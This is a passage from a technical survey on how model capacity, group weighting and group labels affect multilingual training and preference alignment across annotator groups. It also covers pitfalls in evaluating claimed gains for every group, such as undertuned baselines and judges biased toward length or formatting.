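A language with more data needs a larger model to avoid interference from other languages. The 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish pairs and the 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million produced similar curves, and both have about 12 parameters per pair. A language with more data can lose more from sharing a model, because a model trained on it alone could have learned finer detail. By the same reasoning, a majority of annotators would suffer interference before a minority did.

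Training time may explain some of the interference. All runs had the same limit of 100,000 steps, so a joint model with 20% Spanish data trained on each Spanish sentence a fifth as often as the Spanish-only model. The larger models had the same reduced exposure but showed no interference, which suggests that capacity was the cause. However, larger models also learn more per step, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of capacity and training time.

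The choice of other languages mattered little. Shaham and colleagues paired Spanish with French, Czech, Russian or Chinese, and Estonian with Finnish, French, Russian or Chinese. With only 118,000 sentence pairs in the main language, a related partner helped somewhat more than a distant one, but the differences mostly disappeared with the full data. Splitting a fixed amount of data in other languages among 14 languages instead of one helped slightly, though this effect also faded with more data or a larger model.

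The direction of translation mattered more. When the models translated into English, only the smallest showed interference, and only when it had far too much data for its size. Chat models answering different groups in one language may be closer to translation into English, since most of what makes an answer fluent is the same for every group.

### Sampling temperature

Developers of multilingual models usually set group weights through a sampling temperature $T$. They sample a language with share $p$ of the data in proportion to $p^{1/T}$. A temperature of 1 is pooled training, and higher values move the weights toward equal shares. For groups of 900 and 100 pairs, $T=2$ gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and $T=5$ gives 0.61 and 0.39.

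The common choice of $T=5$ comes from Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), who trained a single model on 25 billion sentence pairs covering 103 languages in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. For translation from English, increasing $T$ from 1 to 5 raised the average score for the 25 languages with the least data from 6.2 to 12.8 and lowered it for the 25 with the most from 28.6 to 28.0. Increasing $T$ further to 100 added only 0.1 points for the low-data languages and lowered the average for the high-data ones by another 0.8. They attribute the losses partly to limited capacity, since the joint model was no larger than the single-language ones.

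Shaham and colleagues repeated this comparison at all four model sizes with 15 languages, from Gujarati with 156,000 sentence pairs to Czech with 52 million. The table below averages their BLEU scores over the four languages with the most data and over the other eleven. "Alone" means a separate model for each language.

| Parameters | Top four, alone | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | Other eleven, alone | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
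|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 26.6 | 22.5 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 13.7 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| 44 million | 29.4 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| 176 million | 30.7 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 16.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 |
| 704 million | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 18.5 |

Raising the temperature improves one average and lowers the other in the two smallest models, but going from $T=2$ to $T=5$ lowers both in the two largest. Repetition is a likely cause, because each Gujarati sentence appears in training about 42 times as often at $T=5$ as at $T=1$, and a larger model can memorize more of its training data.

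Moving from $T=1$ to $T=2$ lowered the score of each of the top four languages at every model size, in all 16 cases. The average loss fell from 1.1 points in the smallest model to 0.3 in the largest, and the gain for the other languages fell from 2.8 to 0.8. As in the example with four patterns, greater capacity reduced the majority's loss and made reweighting less useful, but it never turned that loss into a gain.

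Joint training, by contrast, became a Pareto gain at the largest model size. At $T=1$, the number of languages that scored lower than with a separate model was 13 at the smallest size, then 9, 7 and 0 as size increased. The seven at 176 million parameters were the languages with the most data. Some of this improvement comes from weak separate models. Their average score for the eleven smaller languages fell slightly between 44 and 704 million parameters, which suggests that the larger separate models overfitted.

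### How much capacity each added language needs

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, turned this kind of result into a formula. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters to predict text in up to 50 languages, sampled equally, and fitted the loss on each language as

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens in that language and $K$ the number of languages. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last term the loss due to limited data.

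The fitted exponents were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If the number of languages quadruples while the model and the data per language stay the same, the capacity term grows by 16% and the data term shrinks by 5%. Adding languages therefore leaves less capacity for each, but each also needs slightly less data of its own because data from the others helps.

Quadrupling the number of languages without raising the loss takes the least compute with a model 1.4 times as large, trained on 2.74 times as many tokens in total, or about a third fewer per language. The formula behind these figures assumes equal sampling and ignores repeated data, so it doesn't describe a small group whose few examples the model sees many times.

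Longpre and colleagues disagree with Shaham and colleagues about the effect of language similarity. They measured how many tokens a model trained half on one language and half on another needs to match a model trained on only one of them. A score of zero means it needs twice as many, so the other language neither helps nor harms. With 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for the rest. Longpre and colleagues compared far more languages than Shaham and colleagues did, but estimated most scores from a smaller set of direct measurements. Their score also reflects how fast the model trains rather than how well it finally performs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

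The benefits were often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost uncorrelated with how much B helped A. If preference groups behave the same way, knowing that a minority gains from the majority's data would barely help predict whether the majority would gain from the minority's.

### Experts, and an average that hides losses

A mixture-of-experts model stores several versions of some of its layers, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This adds capacity with little extra computation per token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 1 to 32 experts on up to 200 languages, using one expert per token. They measured how much the loss on 12 languages rose when training covered 200 languages instead of those 12, with the same number of tokens for each of the 12.

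| Experts | Rise in loss on the 12 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

Using 32 experts reduced the penalty by 83%, and the reduction ranged from 66% to 84% in repeated runs at one model size. The penalty also depended on the length of training. In the models that used the most parameters per token, training on 200 languages at first gave the 12 languages a lower loss than training on the 12 alone, but later gave them a higher one. With 32 experts, this reversal came after about 2.7 times as much computation. Joint training thus helped while the model still had much to learn, and capacity became the limit only later.

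Dag and colleagues also checked individual languages, which few studies of capacity do. They expanded a 32-expert model from 50 languages to 200 and increased its training until the average loss on the original 50 returned to its old level, which took 1.92 times the computation. The model was still worse than before on 32 of those 50 languages. A setting that made it worse on none of them took 2.32 times the computation. The average can therefore stay the same while results for most groups get worse, even in a model with ample capacity.

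### A theoretical lower limit

In principle, a model needs very little extra space to keep languages apart. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent texts. They required every language to preserve the same similarities between concepts, and translations to lie closer to each other than to anything else. Under these conditions, the number of dimensions has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

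One construction appends a short code for the language to the numbers that represent a concept. The number of well-separated codes grows exponentially with their length, so 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. The same argument suggests that a model could record which group a prompt comes from with very few extra dimensions.

The proof assumes that all languages share the same concepts, related in the same way. It accounts for the capacity needed to label a language but not to store what is particular to it, which is what matters for preference groups. It also shows only that a suitable arrangement exists, not that training finds it. When Bafna and colleagues trained small models on up to 100 languages, the embeddings got worse in four of eight set-ups. In the other four, the amount of text in the evaluated languages generally stayed high, so some of the harm attributed to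 limited capacity may come from giving each language less data.

### Small adapters on large models

Capacity can be limited in preference training even though it usually starts from a model with billions of parameters, because developers often freeze the model and train only a small addition. The usual choice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank $r$. For a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) uses adapters of rank 8 on models with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

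The adapter computes its correction to a layer using only the $r$ numbers that $A$ produces from the layer's input. If two groups' prompts differ only in ways that don't change these numbers, the adapter gives both the same correction at that layer. A large base model can therefore still have too little capacity during preference training, although it may already separate the groups' prompts so well that a small correction is enough.

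When training changes only the last layer, the mathematics shows exactly where the shortage begins. With a uniform reference model and fixed group weights, Ramesh and colleagues show that GR-IPO becomes a weighted regression with the solution

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^{\top} W S)^{-1} S^{\top} W \mathbf{1}$$

Each row of $S$ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, $W$ contains the weights, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If there are as many independent features as pairs, $S$ is invertible and $W$ cancels, leaving $\hat\theta = S^{-1}\mathbf{1}/(2\beta)$. Every pair then has its target margin, and reweighting has no effect. With fewer features than pairs, the weights generally matter. In Ramesh and colleagues' artificial experiment, four features had to fit 300 pairs, so the two groups competed for very little capacity.

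For adapters, *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) predicts that rank must grow roughly in line with the number of distinct tasks, and that adding tasks at a fixed rank causes interference. It recommends sharing an adapter only among related tasks. That is a theoretical argument, and experiments on preference data don't show a simple benefit from higher rank:

- In *LoRTA* (2024), higher rank brought no steady improvement in DPO. An adapter with about 4,000 trainable parameters had a held-out loss similar to that of a LoRA adapter with 524,000.
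- In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), test accuracy rose from 67.6% at rank 4 to 68.7% at rank 16, then fell to 63.8% at rank 64. The model had only 750 training examples, and each figure comes from one run.

Extra rank may also go unused. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) reports that, past a moderate rank, the limiting factor can become the number of directions the optimizer uses rather than the adapter's size. *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that, with ordinary training, the directions used by different tasks' adapters overlapped more as rank rose. More overlap doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, though, and even randomly chosen sets of directions tend to overlap more as they grow.

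Jiang and Sarkar (2026) ran the closest test with several preference groups in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*. They trained both a shared model and a private adapter on top of it for each of five simulated users. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 82% across LoRA ranks from 2 to 16, with no steady trend, and was similar to that of a shared model without private adapters. The model had only 82 million parameters, each user had 120 pairs, and Jiang and Sarkar measured accuracy on the training pairs.

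None of these experiments measures how each group's results change with the rank of a single adapter trained on several groups' preference pairs. It is therefore still unknown how much rank a developer needs to avoid a trade-off between groups.

### What more capacity cannot fix

Some gaps between groups remain as models grow. *AGRO* (2022) tested pretrained models of different sizes on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset that Sagawa and colleagues also used. Larger models were more accurate both on average and on the worst group, but the gap stayed the same. This is a Pareto gain if no group lost accuracy, and it required no change in the weights.

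A model with more capacity can also memorize a small group's few preference pairs more easily. Strong regularization, which group DRO needed in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, limits this memorization but also brings back some of the competition between groups that the extra capacity had removed.

More capacity also can't make up for missing information. In the regression above, suppose two groups choose opposite responses to the same prompt, and the features don't identify the group. Their rows in $S$ are then $s$ and $-s$, so no $\theta$ can give both pairs a positive margin, however many features the model has.

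## When groups want different answers to the same prompt

More capacity, longer training or better regularization can resolve some conflicts between groups, but not those where two groups choose differently between the same two responses to the same prompt. A model with no information about who is asking has to give both groups the same preference probability, so moving it toward one group's view moves it away from the other's.

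### One probability for two groups

Suppose group A makes up 80% of the annotators and chooses the first of two responses 90% of the time. Group B makes up the other 20% and chooses it 20% of the time. If a group chooses the first response with probability $q$ and the model predicts $p$, the group's average loss and the slope of that loss are

$$L = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp}=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

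The slope is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so raising $p$ anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9 lowers A's loss and raises B's. The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the trade-off exists at any model size.

| Training | Prediction | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.76 | 0.390 | 1.197 |
| Equal group weights | 0.55 | 0.618 | 0.758 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
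| Any positive weights, with the group named in the prompt | 0.90 for A, 0.20 for B | 0.325 | 0.500 |

The third row is the same for any two groups that lean in opposite directions, whatever their sizes. When the model predicts 0.5, both groups' losses are log 2, and lowering one raises the other above log 2. If these are the only two groups, the worst-group objective is therefore lowest at the loss where DPO starts, and the model learns nothing.

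Ranking accuracy does not reflect most of this. The model ranks the first response higher under both pooled training and equal weights, so its ranking matches A's choices 90% of the time and B's 20% of the time. Once B's weight passes 4/7, the ranking flips, and the match rates become 10% for A and 80% for B.

Both groups can gain only if the model's prediction starts outside 0.2 to 0.9. This can happen if developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, because training then pushes the prediction toward 1. At 0.99, the losses are 0.47 for A and 3.69 for B. Both losses are higher than under pooled training on individual choices, because even A's members pick the other response one time in ten.

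### Telling the model who is asking

If the prompt names the group, a flexible enough model can give each group its own best prediction, whatever positive weights are used. The lower losses in the last row of the table therefore come from the added information, not from the weights. GR-DPO also uses group labels, so a fair pooled baseline needs the same labels in its prompts.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, tested the effect of telling a 7-billion-parameter model what the user prefers. They defined three pairs of opposed preferences: simple or expert-level, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Each simulated user wanted one option from each pair. The researchers trained one version with ordinary reinforcement learning and a single general reward. For another, they named the user's three preferences in the prompt and rewarded the model for meeting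 them. GPT-4 preferred the second version's answers in 59.5% of comparisons, leaving out ties, and human judges did so in 61.8%.

Adding the preferences to the starting model's prompt, without further training, produced responses that GPT-4 preferred to those from ordinary reinforcement learning 62.2% of the time, but the human judges preferred them only 47.3% of the time. The preferences therefore helped more reliably when training also used them.

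A developer without group labels can still record how divided people are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a collection of reward functions so that the share ranking one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example above, 76 out of 100 functions would rank the first response higher. These collections matched real splits better than the best possible single deterministic reward, which can only put one response ahead of the other. Each reward function leads to its own language model, so someone still has to decide which model answers which user.

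### Opposed preferences and merely different ones

Two groups can want different things without being opposed. If one wants film reviews to be positive and the other wants them short, a short positive review satisfies both. But if annotators see only a long positive review and a short negative one, the groups choose differently, and their preferences look as opposed as those in the table. The groups' losses on this pair conflict, but their win rates need not, because the model can write a third response that both groups prefer.

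Pooled training also treats the two cases differently. Suppose 80% of annotators care only about tone and 20% only about length. Each group picks the review it prefers 95% of the time, and picks at random when the reviews differ only in the quality it ignores. In the pooled data, annotators choose the more positive review with probability 0.86 when only tone differs, and the shorter one with probability 0.59 when only length differs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this data gives a reward of 1.82 for positive tone and 0.36 for brevity, whereas a model fitted to one group's data would give that group's favourite quality a reward of 2.94. Pooling therefore makes the minority's preference about eight times weaker, whereas it reverses that preference when the groups are opposed.

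Equal weights would set both rewards to 0.97. The majority would lose little if the model already made nearly all its reviews positive, and more if fewer were positive.

Forced choices can also exaggerate disagreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead let 20 people in Malaysia mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. An answer could give both dates.

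The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The result shows that people readily accept more than one answer, but not that groups differ in which answers they accept, because Chua and colleagues assigned participants to prompts at random and did not compare groups.

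### A lower bound for pooled rewards

MaxMin-RLHF, introduced earlier as a worst-group method with a separate reward model for each group, comes with a theorem about what pooled rewards cost. For group $u$, the alignment gap is the reward, after the penalty for drifting from the reference model, that the group's own best model would earn minus what the pooled model earns. Chakraborty and colleagues state that

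$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data and $\varepsilon$ measures how far its choices differ from those of other groups. $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe a response, and $\lambda$ is larger when those features separate responses well. The constant β sets the strength of the drift penalty, and $L$ limits how sharply log-probabilities change with probabilities. The bound rises as a group becomes smaller or more unusual.

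With two groups, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.7 in the first example. The product $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is then 0.56 for B and 0.14 for A. These are exactly the distances between the pooled prediction of 0.76 and each group's probability.

The last step of the proof should square the whole distance between two sets of reward parameters, but it mistakenly squares only the denominator. Squaring the numerator too changes 0.56 and 0.14 to 0.31 and 0.02. The bound is then weaker, and B's is sixteen times A's instead of four.

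Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward. It compares the pooled model with a separate model for each group, so it doesn't show that another shared model would do better. If two groups' best models differ, no shared model can match both, and MaxMin-RLHF can only change how much each group loses.

### Group reward models and their win rates

MaxMin-RLHF infers each person's group from their choices, without group labels. It assigns each person to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the main experiments, this placed every simulated user in the right group after four rounds. The method then estimates each group's reward from the language model's current answers and trains the language model to raise the lowest of these rewards. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero point,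 so which group counts as worst-off depends on how the developer puts the two reward models on a common scale.

A small test with GPT-2 used the compatible preferences described above, with 80% of the pairs favouring positive film reviews and 20% favouring short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model and the opposed preferences defined by Jang and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging on behalf of each group, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The ratios compare the number of users from each group who contributed to a single reward model, and each pair of columns lists the majority first.

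| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

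MaxMin-RLHF beat the 1:1 baseline for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. It also beat every skewed baseline for each minority group. But each majority group did slightly better under one of the skewed baselines: 57.78 against 57.50 for simple answers, 55.55 against 54.50 for concise ones and 58.06 against 57.78 for friendly ones. Compared with those three baselines, MaxMin-RLHF trades a loss of at most about one point for the majority against a gain for the minority.

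These differences are hard to interpret because Chakraborty and colleagues do not state the number of judgments. The standard error of about seven points mentioned earlier assumes one judgment for each of the 50 evaluation prompts. There must have been more, because 51.97% and 55.85%, as simple proportions, require at least 127 and 188 judgments respectively. Repeated judgments on the same prompts are not independent, so the true standard error is probably between about four and seven points. Only the eight-point gain for expert-level answers is larger than that.

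For both groups to gain, the judges must also have rewarded something that both groups wanted, such as general quality. If the judges had considered only whether an answer was friendly or unfriendly, every win with one judge would have been a loss with the other, and the two win rates would add up to 100. They add up to about 108 for each 1:1 baseline and to between 110 and 118 for MaxMin-RLHF.

The training data were less opposed than the group names suggest. At a 1:1 ratio, the single reward model for simple and expert-level answers ranked 66.8% of one group's test pairs correctly and 70.4% of the other's. These figures add up to 137.2%, but they would add up to 100% if the groups had given opposite labels to identical pairs. Jang and colleagues had both responses in each pair written to suit the relevant preference, so the groups probably judged different responses.

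MaxMin-RLHF changed more than the weights. It inferred group membership, used two reward models instead of one, and trained on whichever group had the lowest reward. It also appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the comparisons with skewed baselines mix the effect of the method with that of balanced data. The 1:1 comparison avoids that problem but doesn't separate the effect of two reward models from that of the worst-group objective. Separating them would also require training the language model on the average of the two group rewards. In practice, minorities may also supply too little data for their own reward model, a problem that Mukherjee and colleagues' shared-trait method addresses.

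### Measured differences between demographic groups

Real groups may differ less sharply than simulated ones. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a shared pool of 1,761, most of them about gender. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more so than White participants did.

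These gaps can exist even when the groups agree on which answers are better. If one group rates every answer a point higher than another does, both prefer the same answer in any pair, and the extra point cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models with DPO on equal amounts of feedback from each group, starting from seven different base models. Training on feedback from liberals instead of conservatives raised the emotional-awareness score by 0.049, or about five percentage points. Using feedback from White instead of Black participants raised it by 0.046, and using women's instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. The experiment shows that feedback from different groups produces somewhat different models. It doesn't show that either group would be worse off with the other's model, because GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores rather than members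 of the groups. It also did not test reweighting.

People in the same group disagreed substantially when they rated toxicity. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Changing the group weights cannot resolve disagreement within a group.

In another experiment, how the researchers combined disagreeing ratings mattered more than whose feedback they used. Training on every individual rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.229 for average ratings and 0.158 for majority votes. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which keeping only the majority's choice harmed both groups. However, a toxicity score does not measure either group's loss.

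The clearest trade-off in these experiments was between objectives. Training on toxicity ratings alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243, while training on toxicity and emotional awareness together lowered it by 0.159. The combined training did not significantly improve emotional awareness compared with training on toxicity alone.

### Comparing each group with its own best result

Worst-group training can leave a group far from its own best result if another group's loss is higher. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead give every group a guarantee relative to what it could achieve on its own. They consider one prompt with a fixed set of responses, and call a set of probabilities for showing each response a lottery. A group's distortion is

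$$\frac{\text{average value to the group of its own best fixed lottery}}{\text{average value of the responses its members receive}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the group gets as much value as its best fixed lottery would give it, and a distortion of 1.25 means that lottery would give it 25% more.

Their algorithm keeps a lottery for each group. It serves each person a mixture of the lotteries for the groups that person belongs to, then updates those lotteries after the person compares two responses. With enough comparisons, the distortion of every group is at most

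$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The limit is 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$ and 2.07 at $\kappa = 4$. No algorithm can guarantee less if group membership reveals nothing about preferences. If a group's members share a favourite response and the algorithm may always show it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

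The limit grows with $\kappa$ because comparisons don't measure how much people care. Suppose $\kappa$ is 4, and 17% of people value one response at 1 and the alternatives at 0. The other 83% value that response at 0 and the alternatives at 0.1. Every comparison then splits evenly across the population, but the first response has twice the average value of the alternatives. Group weights have the same problem, because choosing them when preferences are opposed means deciding whose interests matter more, and preference pairs alone can't settle that.

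Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings that a language model playing 16 personas gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the average distortion of the worst-served group, so lower is better. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a single lottery that no alternative beats in comparisons across the whole population.

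| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, without group labels | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of group labels, since both use the same algorithm. In the coffee study, the groupwise version had lower distortion than all three alternatives in every group, which is a Pareto gain from added information. The two methods without group labels raised average value over no training but lowered it for several groups. Training improved results much more in the other study, partly because two of the six answers were wrong, and avoiding wrong answers helps nearly everyone.

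The coffee result may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after looking at part of the data and included some with unusual preferences. The experiments also used a few fixed options and did not train a language model. The method doesn't help when a person's groups are unknown at the time of answering.

### Scaling rewards separately for each group

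Group labels can also change how training measures success. In standard Group Relative Policy Optimization, each answer's score depends on how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare it instead with all past rewards for the user's preference group. If $R$ is an answer's reward, the two scores are

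$$\frac{R-\mu_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{R-\mu_{\text{group}}}{\sigma_{\text{group}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each comparison.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which film a user would watch next. Both methods included the user's profile and viewing history in the prompts, so the personalized version had no extra information in its prompts. The table gives accuracy and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, in percentage points.

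| Training | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.9 | 12.5 |
| Past rewards, all users in one group | 73.0 | 10.1 |
| Past rewards, ten groups of similar users | 75.7 | 11.3 |
| Past rewards, ten random groups | 72.0 | 18.4 |

Most of the gain disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to groups at random, so the gain depended largely on meaningful groups. But higher average accuracy and a smaller gap don't prove that every group gained.

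They report results for each group in two writing tasks, book reviews and descriptions of music. A language-model judge preferred the personalized version's text in every group on both tasks. This is the closest these experiments come to a Pareto gain, though the overall advantage in music was small, with win rates of 50% to 56% depending on the judge and its instructions. In the book task, the groups were star ratings and the prompt stated which rating the review should have, so the groups had different prompts and their preferences did not conflict on the same input.

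Wang and colleagues argue that the standard method neglects groups whose answers nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. In their example, groups with success rates of 90%, 10% and 50% produce training signals of strength 0.6, 0.6 and 1. But if every prompt in a group has the same success rate, the group's mean and standard deviation match those of its prompts, so the personalized method produces the same three strengths.

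The methods differ when some prompts in a group are easier than others. If all the answers to one prompt earn the same reward, the standard method learns nothing from them, while the personalized method reinforces them all if that reward is above the group's average. The personalized method's advantage may therefore come from using more of the training data rather than from a better balance between groups. It also learned faster, and both methods used the same settings, so longer training or separate tuning might reduce the advantage.

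## How to tell a real gain for every group from an apparent one

Most of the shared gains described so far have another possible explanation, such as a higher learning rate for the robust method or a judge that rewards longer answers. Such errors often raise every group's score at once, so the result looks like a Pareto gain.

### Differences in training

An undertuned baseline makes every group appear to gain. Mahadik and colleagues tested combinations of learning rate and β at 4 billion parameters, and the best scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which means it would win 84.5% of direct comparisons between them. DPO improved the starting model by only 176 points, and the worst combinations left it weaker than before preference training. Each combination was run only once, so luck accounts for some of the gap between best and worst.

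To avoid this error, researchers can search for the best settings separately for each method, with the same number of trials, rather than copying one method's settings to the other. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to a second preference dataset, the settings that had ranked best of nine on the first ranked worst at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. Reweighting also changes the effective mix of training pairs, so it may require different settings. The search need not take much compute, because the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90.

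Trying more settings for one method than for another creates a false gain even if all the settings are equally good. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 30 trials will beat the best of three by about 2.4 points on average.

A fair comparison also adjusts both methods' settings by the same criterion. In the five-country experiment, Ramesh and colleagues lowered IPO's learning rate when average validation loss stopped improving, but lowered GR-IPO's when worst-group loss stopped improving. This favours GR-IPO on worst-group loss, one of the measures they report.

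Group weights can act like a higher learning rate. The factor $\alpha_g N/N_g$ in GR-DPO averages one, but under plain gradient descent individual steps can be much longer than in pooled training. If a group supplies 10% of the data and has a weight of 0.78, the factor is 7.8 for its pairs and 0.24 for all other pairs. Adam partly offsets this. Longer steps can help every group if pooled training was too slow, or hurt every group if the pooled learning rate was already near the highest stable value.

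Sampling groups in proportion to their weights, instead of rescaling the loss, gives the same average gradient with steps of ordinary size. The baseline's learning rate search should also extend above the highest rate the robust method uses.

Extra training steps, data or group information usually help every group, even without reweighting. The robust method and its baseline should therefore use the same preference pairs and the same amount of computation, including any spent on finding the weights. DoReMi, for example, trains two small models before the main one, and these should count toward its compute total. If the robust method uses group labels, a second comparison should put those labels in both methods' prompts. Any gain that disappears in this comparison arose because the original prompts didn't show who was asking.

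### Checkpoints chosen on the test groups

Training produces many checkpoints, and choosing among them by test score biases the reported score upward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will then overstate the true score by about 3.1 points on average. The bias is largest for small groups, because their scores are the noisiest.

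Kurin and colleagues list four earlier papers on multi-task training that reported results on the validation data. On the CelebA face images, Xin and colleagues found that weighted sums had an average error half a point lower on validation data than on test data. That gap is larger than the gap between weighted sums and MGDA on the test data.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) avoids the problem by using win rate on held-out prompts from one dataset to select DPO settings and checkpoints, then reporting results on a different benchmark. With several groups, researchers also have to evaluate all of them at the same checkpoint, because reporting each group's score from its own best checkpoint gives a combination of scores that no single model achieved.

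### Judges that favour length or formatting

If training makes answers longer or adds formatting, a judge that favours these features will give both groups higher win rates. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judge models on pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and it was at least 0.40 for four of the five judges. Two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

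A bias this large can produce a substantial false gain. A score of 0.68 means that a formatted answer beats an equally good plain one 84% of the time, counting ties as half a win. If the opponent always writes plain prose and training raises the share of formatted answers from 50% to 70%, the win rate rises by 6.8 points in every group, even if the content of the answers doesn't change.

The effect of length depended more on the judge. When one answer was a copy of the other padded to about 2.8 times its length, the bias ranged from −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer, to 0.44. The order of the answers had almost no effect. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Mahadik and colleagues found that two judge models ranked DPO settings similarly for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but judges that agree may still share a bias.

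Human raters can also be swayed by length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters preferred the better of two outputs 70.3% of the time when it was usually also longer. When the researchers replaced the weaker output with one longer than the better output, the rate fell to 43.7%. The average of the two figures, 57.0%, estimates how often raters would prefer the better output if length were balanced. The replacement outputs may also have differed in quality from the originals, so length may not explain the whole drop.

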